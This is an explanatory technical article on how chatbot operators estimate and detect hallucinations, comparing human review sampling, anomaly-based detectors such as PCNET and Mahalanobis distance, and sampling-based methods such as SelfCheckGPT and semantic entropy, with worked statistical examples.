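Paying reviewers for more hours does not guarantee more attention. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites vigilance research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. If 2% of answers contain a hallucination and each answer takes five minutes to check, a reviewer encounters one about every four hours. Checking claims against documents is more active than watching a screen, so the finding may not fully apply, but operators should be wary of assuming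 that reviewers read as well in the eighth hour as in the first.

### Reading more where errors are likely

If 2% of answers contain hallucinations, reviewers reading a simple random sample spend nearly all their time on sound answers. Stratified sampling can direct more of that time to risky answers. The operator divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each.

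Suppose 10,000 of the day's answers concern fees and refunds, and 11% of these contain a hallucination, compared with 1% of the other 90,000. Reviewers read 200 answers from each group, with these average results:

| | Answers that day | Read | Hallucinations found | Answers represented by each one read | Estimated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and refunds | 10,000 | 200 | 22 | 50 | 1,100 |
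| Everything else | 90,000 | 200 | 2 | 450 | 900 |
| Total | 100,000 | 400 | 24 | | 2,000 |

The reviewers find 24 hallucinations instead of eight for the same work. But 24 out of 400 is 6%, three times the true rate, because half the sample came from a tenth of the traffic. The operator corrects for this by multiplying each group's hallucination rate by its share of the traffic and adding the results:

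(0.10 × 11%) + (0.90 × 1%) = 2%

In this example, the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 400. It becomes less precise if the operator samples too heavily from the risky group. With 360 answers from fees and refunds and 40 from everything else, reviewers would find about 40 hallucinations. However, on two days out of three the 40 ordinary answers would contain no hallucinations, and the estimate would be about 1.1%. One hallucination among them would raise it to about 3.4%. This variation might be acceptable if the operator mainly wants to find errors to repair, but not if it publishes the rate.

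Risk-weighted sampling gives each answer its own chance of selection, based on features such as its topic or length. Each reviewed answer then counts as one divided by that chance, so an answer with a 1-in-50 chance counts as 50 answers. The operator has to record the chance at the time of selection. Every answer must also have some chance of selection, because reweighting can't recover errors among apparently safe answers if the program never selects them.

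Grow Therapy, a US mental health company, uses a version of this method for an AI coach for clients between therapy sessions. In an account written largely by the company's employees, Scult and colleagues report more than 350,000 conversations. Clinicians review safety events first and read a larger share of conversations that are unusually long or have low automated ratings. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline. The account covers quality and safety in general, so it does not show how many more hallucinations this approach would find.

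Stratified sampling can also help test a scoring program. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) selected 375 exchanges from 810 simulated conversations, with between 31 and 47 from each of ten levels of an automated safety score. This let clinicians check the scores across the whole range, including levels that a simple random sample might barely cover. The unweighted share of unsafe replies in such a sample doesn't show how common they are.

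### What a random sample misses

A small topic can have a serious problem without affecting the overall rate much. Suppose 500 of the day's answers concern inheritance tax and a fifth of them are wrong. A random sample of 400 from all the day's answers contains two on the topic on average, and on most days it includes none of the wrong ones. After 30 days, reviewers will have read about 60 answers on inheritance tax and found about 12 hallucinations, while users will have received 3,000 hallucinations on the topic. Only an operator who records topics will notice that the 12 all concern inheritance tax. Sampling the topic separately would reveal the problem sooner, but the operator has to suspect the topic first.

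Less common languages raise the same difficulty and also need reviewers who can read them. If 1% of answers are in Welsh, the daily sample contains about four. An operator without a Welsh-speaking reviewer may skip those four, and the published rate will cover only the languages the reviewers know. Reviewing 400 answers in each of ten languages would take ten times the labour. Dentan and colleagues used language models to label most of their data partly because human labelling would make adding languages "prohibitively expensive".

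Long conversations are expensive to review because a late answer may depend on something the user wrote 30 messages earlier. Reviewers who see only the final question and answer can miss a contradiction with the earlier text. Reading the whole conversation solves this but may take far longer than five minutes.

Checking several answers from each conversation may save time, but the answers are not independent, since a chatbot that misreads a customer's contract early on may repeat the mistake. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent answers by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per conversation and ρ measures how similar errors are within a conversation. With four answers from each of 100 conversations and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 1.9, so the 400 answers give only as much precision as about 210 independent ones.

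### Privacy limits on reading conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, money and families, and may not expect a stranger to read what they write. Grow Therapy restricts access to conversations to designated quality staff and the client's own therapist. This protects clients but leaves fewer possible reviewers, and would prevent the company from using crowd workers. Rao and colleagues cite similar obstacles to sharing logs between organisations. Logs may contain personal data that an operator cannot legally share without consent, and the operator may have promised business customers not to share them. An operator that wants to outsource its review could face both obstacles.

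Removing names and account numbers before review only partly protects users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a study of real chatbot conversations in which software for detecting personal information mostly missed the sensitive content in sexually explicit storytelling. They also cite a warning that timestamps and activity details can help outsiders identify a user. Summaries of many conversations expose less about each person, but a reviewer cannot check a particular claim from a summary of topics.

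Removing more information also makes answers harder to check. A reviewer cannot tell whether "your refund arrived on Tuesday" is true without the customer's payment record. In a study by Stoianov and colleagues, a program checked 8,680 factual claims from human operators' replies against the company's documents and the customer records available to its AI agent. The program could not fully verify about a quarter of the claims, and about half of those concerned missing or incomplete customer records. A human reviewer with the same access would have to leave many of those claims undecided.

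Privacy rules can also bias the estimated rate. Suppose business contracts bar reviewers from reading 20,000 of the day's 100,000 answers, and 6% of those contain a hallucination, compared with 1% of the other 80,000. A random sample of the readable answers would give an estimate of about 1%, half the true rate, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. The operator could ask some business customers to consent to review, or to check a sample themselves and return only the labels. Customers who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the operator should report the rate with the share of traffic it covers.

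## Can a hallucination be recognised as a statistical outlier?

An operator that can't pay people to read every answer can have a program score them all. Anomaly detection is attractive for this because it needs only a set of reference answers that the operator considers normal, not the right answer to each question. The operator can often use the same set to choose the threshold for flagging an answer. If 5% of the sound reference answers score above 3.2, flagging everything above 3.2 should give a false positive rate of about 5%, or 4,900 false alarms a day in the running example, provided that new sound answers resemble the reference answers.

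This procedure controls false alarms but leaves recall unknown. If hallucinations score no higher than sound answers, the same threshold will catch only 5% of them, no more than flagging 5% of answers at random would. Whether hallucinations score higher depends on what the program measures.

### The probability of the words

The simplest anomaly score uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. It is their average negative log-probability:

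score = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ | question, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

T is the number of words, and wₜ is the word at position t. A word with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and less probable words add more. Suppose the shop's chatbot writes "within 30 days", and the three words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.99. The average is 0.57 (using natural logarithms). If it had instead written "14" with a probability of 0.9, the average would have been 0.07. Many researchers report perplexity, which is the exponential of this average.

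The wrong number is much harder to spot in a longer answer. If the phrase is part of a 30-word answer whose other words average 0.1, the two scores become 0.15 and 0.10. A phrase may also have a low probability because the same thing can be said in other words, such as "up to 30 days" instead of "within 30 days".

Perplexity's performance varies widely between models, so an operator cannot assume that a result from one will hold for another. *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Belebele, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.44 for Llama-2-7B, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.92 for a later Llama model trained for long reasoning.

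*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks and three small open models. It found that the probability of the whole answer was a strong baseline given how little computation it needs. But this probability falls as an answer gets longer, and longer answers may contain more errors. On RAGTruth, a set of document-based answers with human labels, hallucination rates for Llama-2-13B rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. Word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 scores for that model and task. An operator testing an anomaly score should therefore compare it with word count.

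### Distance from normal hidden states

A detector can also use the model's internal calculations. At each word and layer, a language model computes a hidden state, a vector of often thousands of numbers that represents the text so far. If normal answers produce hidden states in one region, a state far outside it might indicate a hallucination. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far away a state is, allowing for the way normal states are spread out:

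D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the new hidden state, μ is the average of the reference states, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in a state varies and how the numbers vary together. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) states that the method assumes the reference states follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions.

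Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them, so that when one is high the other usually is too. The states (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are very different:

- for (2, 2), D² = (4 + 4 − 6.4) / 0.36 = 4.4, so D is 2.1;
- for (2, −2), D² = (4 + 4 + 6.4) / 0.36 = 40, so D is 6.3.

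If normal states follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, 5% of them lie at a Mahalanobis distance of more than 2.45 from the mean. A threshold at that distance would pass (2, 2), which follows the usual pattern of the two coordinates rising together, and flag (2, −2), which breaks it.

For real models, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) suggests averaging the hidden states of all the words in an answer. It also describes a relative version, which subtracts a measure of how far the answer is from a large collection of general text. This is meant to keep the detector from flagging an answer merely because it is unusual text.

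In the independent comparison by Agnimo and colleagues, the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst-performing scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. A third variant, which first reduces the number of dimensions, was among the worst five in seven. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that a model produces hallucinated answers in the same way as its other answers, so their hidden states need not be atypical. They add that the choice of layer or reference data may also have hurt the results. The three models tested date from 2023, and larger ones might behave differently, but these scores are a poor default for an operator who hasn't tested them on its own traffic.

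Hallucinations may also differ from sound answers in how widely the hidden states of an answer's words spread around their centre. A detector discards this spread if it averages the states into one vector before measuring the distance. Ding and colleagues measured the spread on school-level maths problems. The states lay closer together in wrong answers than in right ones, and the spread alone gave an AUROC of 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B.

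### Other definitions of normal

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines four scores because no single score is reliable everywhere. The method samples 20 answers to each question, and each score measures how much those answers differ. One of the scores, semantic entropy, measures differences in meaning. The method then compares each score with its values for 1,000 questions that the model usually answers correctly. If only four of those questions have a score at least as high as the new question's, the p-value for that score is (1 + 4) / (1 + 1,000), or about 0.005.

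Flagging a question whenever any of four p-values fell below 10% would raise too many false alarms, with a rate of up to 34% if the measures were independent. The method therefore sorts the p-values and applies a stricter limit to the smallest. With the overall false positive rate held at 10%, it detected 57% to 71% of the questions labelled as hallucination-prone in CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and 82% to 91% in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On CoQA, the best single measure for each model did slightly better than the combination, but combining the measures avoided the risk of choosing a poor one. For one model, a measure of shared wording detected 73% on CoQA, the most of any method, but only 45% on TriviaQA, the least.

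The researchers labelled whole questions rather than individual answers. They called a question hallucination-prone if more than two of its 20 sampled answers shared too little wording with the reference answer. A user could therefore have received a correct answer to a question with that label, and a correct paraphrase could count as an error. For the hypothetical service, the method would require two million extra answers a day, and a 10% false positive rate would mean 9,800 false alarms.

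For a chatbot that answers from documents, the documents can serve as the norm. In *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) compared the distribution of hidden states across the words of the prompt, including any retrieved passages, with the distribution across the words of the answer. They assigned a higher hallucination score when the two distributions were further apart. On short answers from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with labels from GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.78 to 0.94 across three models. On longer answers with human labels, which the researchers consider more representative of real use, it was only 0.64 to 0.69 for questions and 0.53 to 0.60 for news summaries. The method would probably also struggle with the kettle answer, because "30 days" and "14 days" are about the same subject and differ by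 one number.

*Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PALE, a method that compares each answer with two reference groups. PALE prompts a language model to write both truthful and hallucinated answers and fits a Gaussian distribution to the hidden states of each group. A new answer's score is its distance from the hallucinated group minus its distance from the truthful group. A high score should therefore indicate a truthful answer, although the paper's explanation of the formula reverses this. The paper reports a 6.55% improvement over a competitive baseline on question-answering tests. PALE needs no human annotation, but errors generated on request may differ from those a model makes when it answers users normally. Ren and colleagues saw the same weakness in many test sets.

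### How PCNET works

*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for the outlier approach. It reports almost perfect detection on three of four datasets with PCNET, a system that scores an answer in a single pass.

PCNET takes the final-layer hidden state at the last word, which can have 4,096 numbers. A small neural network compresses this to 128 numbers, written z. A probabilistic circuit then estimates how densely sound answers are packed around z. The circuit combines simple distributions for the individual numbers by adding and multiplying them, which makes the estimate quick to compute. The anomaly score is −log C(z), where C(z) is the circuit's output. It is high where sound answers are rare. The paper describes the output as unnormalised, so the score can rank answers but isn't a probability.

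The researchers train the compressing network and the circuit together on 250 sound and 250 hallucinated examples, while the language model itself stays fixed. Training minimises this loss:

loss = α × E[−log C(z⁺)] + (1 − α) × E[max(0, γ + log C(z⁻) − log C(z⁺))]

E denotes an average over the examples, z⁺ comes from a sound answer, and z⁻ comes from a hallucinated one. The part multiplied by α (set to 0.8) rewards a high density around sound answers. The rest penalises any hallucinated example whose log-density is not at least γ (set to 5) below that of its sound counterpart. If the sound example has a log-density of −2 and the hallucinated one −4, the gap is only 2 and the penalty is 3. Training then widens the gap until it reaches 5, at which point the density around the sound example is about 148 times that around the hallucinated one.

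Finally, the researchers choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on labelled validation examples. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The PCNET tests used four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets: CoQA, TriviaQA, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC for PCNET first and for the word-probability score second.

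| Model | CoQA | SQuAD v2.0 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.95 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 0.61 | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.96 / 0.55 | 0.97 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.49 |

In practice, the difference between the datasets would greatly affect how many hallucinations a detector catches. Suppose the scores of sound and hallucinated answers followed bell curves of equal width, and the operator allowed 4,900 false alarms a day. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch about 1,790 of the 2,000 hallucinations. At 0.81 it would catch about 690, and at 0.66 about 290. In the last case, only 5.6% of flagged answers would contain a hallucination, less than three times the share in a random sample.

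### What the PCNET results show

PCNET is partly a classifier, because it learns from labelled hallucinations as well as normal examples and moves the hallucinations into low-density regions. A strict anomaly detector learns only from normal examples. PCNET's results therefore don't show that hallucinations would be outliers without this training. The paper varies the number of training examples and the size of the compressed state, but doesn't test PCNET without the contrastive part of the loss. None of its four baselines is an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels, so the benefit of estimating a density remains unknown. A kind of hallucination absent from the training examples might not fall in a low-density region.

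The baselines' F1 scores also make them look better at detecting hallucinations than they are. On a test set where half the answers are hallucinated, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. On TruthfulQA, every baseline has an F1 of 0.67 or 0.68 for every model, including AutoFact, whose AUROC of about 0.34 is far worse than guessing. PCNET's F1 there ranges from 0.69 to 0.78, so for the smallest model it barely improves on flagging everything. At the running example's 2% base rate, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.04.

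Nielsen and colleagues also used PCNET as a gate that triggers a correction method when the score is high. The gate fired on 41% to 78% of prompts, depending on the model. These rates are probably averages across all four datasets, because the paper gives identical rates for each. Half the answers in the correction tests were hallucinated, so a gate that fired on 78% of prompts must have fired on at least 56% of the sound answers, even if it caught every hallucination. The detector itself would raise somewhat fewer false alarms, because the gate is designed to start firing a little below the detection threshold. The 78% rate still suggests that the gate was not very selective for the smallest of the four models, where that rate occurred.

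A more serious doubt is whether each model wrote its own answers. AutoFact checks whether a passage supports an answer, so its score should depend on what each model wrote. Yet its AUROC is nearly the same for all four models: about 0.56 on CoQA, 0.58 on SQuAD, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on TruthfulQA. Models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters are unlikely to make such similar mistakes. The most likely explanation is that the researchers supplied the same answers to every model.

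The appendix supports this explanation. It refers to "the dataset's stored answers", and its examples of hallucinations from TriviaQA include "PARIS" as Henry VIII's second wife and "Jonathan Swift" as what people with thalassophobia fear. These look like correct answers to other questions. The paper never states that the researchers supplied the answers. If they did, PCNET may have learned to recognise answers that don't fit their questions, which is much easier than recognising a believable error in the model's own writing. TruthfulQA's false answers, such as taking antibiotics for a viral infection, are believable, and PCNET performs much worse on that dataset.

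### True but unusual, false but familiar

A model trained on many texts that recommend antibiotics for colds may give that advice with high probability and an ordinary hidden state, so an outlier detector can miss the error. *D-Score* (2026) presents another hidden-state detector and avoids part of this problem by defining a hallucination narrowly, as an unsupported claim to which the model assigns a low internal belief. This definition excludes falsehoods that the model represents as true, although they still misinform customers.

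The opposite error is to flag a correct answer because it is rare. In an example from the PCNET appendix, the gate fired on "Bechuanaland", the correct answer to a TriviaQA question about Botswana's name before 1966. It also fired on "Kent", the correct answer to a question about a county flag with a white horse, and the correction method replaced it with "Hampshire". A service that mostly answers in English might get similar false alarms on its few Welsh answers. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to reduce such errors, but it performed no better than the plain version in the comparison of 46 scores.

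Both errors can occur together after a change in the facts. Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, and all the reference answers date from before the change. An answer that still gives 30 days will look normal, while the correct answer may look unusual. The operator can update the reference answers, but human reviewers have to confirm that the new ones are correct. If reviewers with 70% recall read 500 answers containing ten hallucinations, they will leave about three in the reference set. Those three are likely to be the most plausible, so the detector will treat the hardest cases as normal.

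Whether an answer is an outlier also depends on the other answers. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) looks for outliers among several answers to the same question. When few of the answers were hallucinated, its measures identified the hallucinations as outliers. When more than three quarters were hallucinated, the pattern reversed because true answers were now in the minority.

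### What an operator needs to run these detectors

An operator can examine hidden states only if it runs the model itself or its provider shares them. Many firms rent a model through an interface that returns only text and sometimes word probabilities. Li and colleagues note in their multiple-testing paper that closed models do not expose their internals. Firms using such models therefore cannot apply the Mahalanobis distance, PALE or PCNET in their usual form. They could pass the text through a separate open model and examine its hidden states, but the score would then measure how unusual the text is for that second model.

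An operator with its own model can recover hidden states later by feeding a recorded question and answer back through the same model, so it doesn't have to save them while users wait. Agnimo and colleagues recovered word probabilities for RAGTruth's stored answers this way. But a new model version produces different hidden states, so the operator has to refit the detector and set a new threshold.

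PCNET also needs labelled hallucinations. At a base rate of 2%, finding 250 in a random sample means reading about 12,500 answers, which takes 1,042 hours at five minutes each. A smaller set may be enough for easy cases, since PCNET came close to its best AUROC on CoQA with 100 examples, half of them hallucinated. On TruthfulQA, it kept improving up to 750 examples. Collecting examples from user complaints takes less work, but complaints over-represent errors that are easy to notice.

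## Do repeated answers to the same question expose a hallucination?

An operator that receives only text from a rented model can still ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. A language model usually draws each word at random according to its probabilities, so well-learned facts tend to recur and invented details tend to vary. A model trained on many articles about Lionel Messi will nearly always continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so the choice may change from one run to the next.

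### SelfCheckGPT

The Messi example comes from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which presents a detector built on this idea. The detector has the model generate 20 more answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1, a setting that lets less probable words through. In the most accurate version, a language model then checks whether each of these samples supports each sentence of the original answer. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and a sentence's score is the average over the 20 samples. If a sentence gives a chemist's birthplace as Leeds, and the results are "yes" for three samples and "no" for 17, it scores 0.85.

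GPT-3 wrote the 238 Wikipedia-style test passages, which were mostly about people. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly inaccurate. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples and reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across thresholds. Random guessing would score 0.73, the proportion of sentences judged inaccurate.

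| Score | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.73 |
| Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 0.82 |
| Multiple-choice questions answered from the samples | 0.84 |
| Rarest word across the samples | 0.86 |
| Contradiction, judged by a small trained model | 0.93 |
| Support, judged by a prompted language model | 0.93 |
| GPT-3's own probabilities, average word | 0.83 |
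| GPT-3's own probabilities, least probable word | 0.88 |

The two best versions clearly beat GPT-3's own word probabilities, but the other three did worse than looking for the least probable word. Precision was also high in large part because most sentences in the test set were wrong. On a harder task, finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, the best version scored 0.53, compared with 0.30 for guessing.

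Manakul and colleagues admit that this version is computationally heavy. Checking a passage of about eight sentences takes 20 extra passages and 160 yes-or-no prompts. But fewer extra passages may be enough. With four instead of 20, the correlation between the passage scores and the human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### How semantic entropy works

Comparing the wording of answers causes false alarms, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

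The method first samples ten answers. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. A language model makes this judgement with the question in view, since "Paris" says little without it. Finally, the method computes the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c. The standard version calculates it from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in the group. A "discrete" version, for models that return only text, uses the share of answers that fall in the group and performs about as well.

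Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot how long they have to return a kettle. Of ten sampled answers, five give 30 days, three give 14 and two give 28. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers gave 30 days in different words, there would be one group and the entropy would be 0. Ten different periods would give the maximum, 2.30.

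This score describes the question rather than the answer the customer received. If the policy is 30 days, half the samples are right, and the chatbot may well have sent the customer a correct answer. A high score is a reason to check, but the operator still needs a source to find out which group is correct.

Requiring entailment in both directions can also be too strict. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were "1 October 1998" and others were "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method split them into two groups and flagged a correct answer.

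Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and school maths. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping, 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUROC of 0.79 would let an operator catch about 610 of the day's 2,000 hallucinations with 4,900 false alarms, compared with about 350 without grouping.

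These models date from 2023. The researchers also withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. The 0.79 figure may therefore not apply to a chatbot that answers from supplied documents.

### What each answer costs

For the hypothetical service, taking ten samples per answer means generating a million extra answers a day. The grouping step compares each new answer with one member of every existing group until it finds a match. Each comparison uses up to two entailment checks, one in each direction. Grouping ten answers takes nine comparisons and 18 checks if they all agree, and 45 comparisons and up to 90 checks if they all differ. The service would need 1.8 million to 9 million checks a day, although a small specialised model can do them.

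Checking longer answers takes much more computation. Two runs of the same biography may describe different parts of a life without contradicting each other, so comparing whole passages reveals little. Farquhar and colleagues have a language model split the passage into claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. The original model answers every question three times, and the method averages the entropies. Checking the four claims in the kettle answer this way would take 72 short extra answers. The method outperformed two simpler ways of asking the model about each claim, but they tested it on only 150 claims, 45 of them false, from 21 biographies written by GPT-4.

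### Predicting disagreement from a single pass

The model's hidden states may already indicate whether repeated answers would disagree. A semantic entropy probe is a small classifier that estimates this from the hidden states, so the operator needs to sample repeated answers only for a set of training questions. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, train a probe on the hidden states of the question, with high or low semantic entropy as the target. Training needs no human labels. The trained probe scores a new question with one small calculation on hidden states the model computes anyway.

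The savings come with some loss of accuracy. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the original work as finding these probes competitive with sampling but less accurate. A probe trained to imitate semantic entropy will also tend to share its mistakes, including missing any falsehood that the model repeats consistently.

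Another option is to train the model to judge, before it answers, whether it can solve a problem. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for solvable and unsolvable problems) of 0.80 on maths, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy from five answers. But a problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded, so a user could still receive a wrong answer to a problem classed as solvable.

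### Flagging invented names as the model writes

A single score for a long answer doesn't tell a reviewer where to look. Obeso and colleagues train probes to flag individual entities, such as names, dates and citations, while the model is still writing. The simplest probe computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word):

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the token's hidden state near the end of the network, w and b are learned from examples, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Because an error often sits in one token, training rewards a high score on that token even if the rest of the phrase scores low. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong.

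Obeso and colleagues trained probes on labels that came from outside the model. They had models write long, detailed answers to prompts about topics such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and marked it as supported or not. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. A more elaborate probe, which adds small trainable layers to the model, reached 0.90. Unlike the simple probe, these layers can change what the model writes, so the training includes a penalty for such changes.

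The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities (95% interval: 71% to 92%). When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them but marked 16% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. The procedure also labels an entity as hallucinated if the search finds too little information to decide, so a probe trained on these labels may learn to flag true but obscure names.

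False alarms also accumulate over a long answer. If a probe wrongly flags 5% of correct entities and an answer contains 20 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the alarms are independent. An operator who wants to flag whole answers would need a false-alarm rate per entity well below the usual 5%.

Even so, this is the most practical of these methods for long answers, because it needs no extra generations and points to a specific phrase. The probes also worked on text written by models other than the one they were trained on, so an operator that rents a closed model could try running its answers through a separate open model fitted with a probe. The probes are less useful for errors that involve no entity. In the kettle answer, a probe might flag "30 days" but could miss "free of charge", which contains no name, date or citation.

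### When the model repeats the same falsehood

The main objection to sampling is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and claim to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. NIST uses the word much more broadly. A model that learned a common misconception from its training text, or that makes the same reasoning mistake on every run, may produce ten matching answers and an entropy of 0.

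Phillips and colleagues investigated how much this matters in practice. Their paper, from March 2026, covers four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine) and MedicalQA. They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a classifier that predicts from the hidden states of the question whether the model's answer will be right. Unlike a semantic entropy probe, it learns from answers already marked right or wrong. The AUROCs on TriviaQA were:

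| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Despite Qwen's seemingly respectable 0.844, many of its answers, both correct and hallucinated, had an entropy close to 0. Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions score exactly 0 and the model gets 60 of those wrong. If an operator lets the model answer only these 600 questions, the error rate will be 10%. No threshold can lower it to 5%, because the 60 wrong answers have the same score as the 540 right ones. Phillips and colleagues saw a similar limit with Ministral on BioASQ, where the entropy-based scores could keep the hallucination rate at or below 15% only if the system declined to answer nearly every question.

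They combine both scores in a logistic regression, a simple formula that weights them to produce one estimate of risk. The correctness probe gave different scores from one another to many answers whose semantic entropy was 0, and the hallucinations among them often received higher risk scores. Averaged over the four models, the combination improved detection on all three datasets. It also usually brought the actual error rate closer to the operator's target, but on MedicalQA, the hardest dataset, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help meet the target.

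The paper's claim that these gains need no more than a single pass through the model is true of the probes, but an operator who combines the correctness probe with full semantic entropy still has to generate the samples. The correctness probe also needs labelled answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier performed worse when the new questions differed from its training questions. The tests covered only short answers from small models, so they don't show how often today's largest models repeat the same falsehood.

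### Inventions that follow from earlier ones

In a long answer, a chatbot may follow one invention with others that fit it. After making up a scientist, for example, it may add a birthplace, a university and a prize. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one unsupported claim followed another in answers that also contained supported claims. For Qwen3-8B, 50% of claims directly after an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those directly after a supported one.

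The paper, from July 2026, argues that detectors based on the model's own uncertainty largely miss these later inventions. The model is uncertain when it starts to invent, but once the false detail is in the text, the model continues fluently and its uncertainty drops within about one word. To test this, Chakrabarti computed semantic entropy for unsupported claims from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using 25 fresh answers to each prompt. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for later inventions in a run than for the first one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also nearly four times as many later inventions as first ones (10,900 against 2,858).

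The scoring method could also explain this drop. Each of the 25 answers counted as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the entropy measured how evenly the answers were spread across these three groups. If none of the 25 mentions the invented prize, all fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is 0. SelfCheckGPT would treat the same result as strong evidence of a hallucination, since no sample supports the claim. The apparent failure to detect hallucinations may therefore be partly due to how semantic entropy was adapted here.

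The test also compared unsupported claims only with one another. If entropy falls just as much for true claims later in an answer, the detector may still separate true claims from false ones as well as it did at the start. Chakrabarti doesn't claim to have compared detectors directly, and the labels came from an AI system with web search.

The concern is still reasonable, especially for the long-answer version of semantic entropy, which shows the model the text written so far before asking each question again. If that text already contains the invented scientist, the model may give the same invented university three times. An operator could leave out the earlier text, but many questions would then be unclear.

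### Which hallucinations vary and which repeat

For an operator, what matters is how an error behaves when the system runs again under the same conditions.

| What the chatbot does | Likely result of ten runs | What semantic entropy does |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a court case | A different case each time | Flags it |
| Misreads a figure in a long document | Sometimes a different figure | Flags it if the figure changes |
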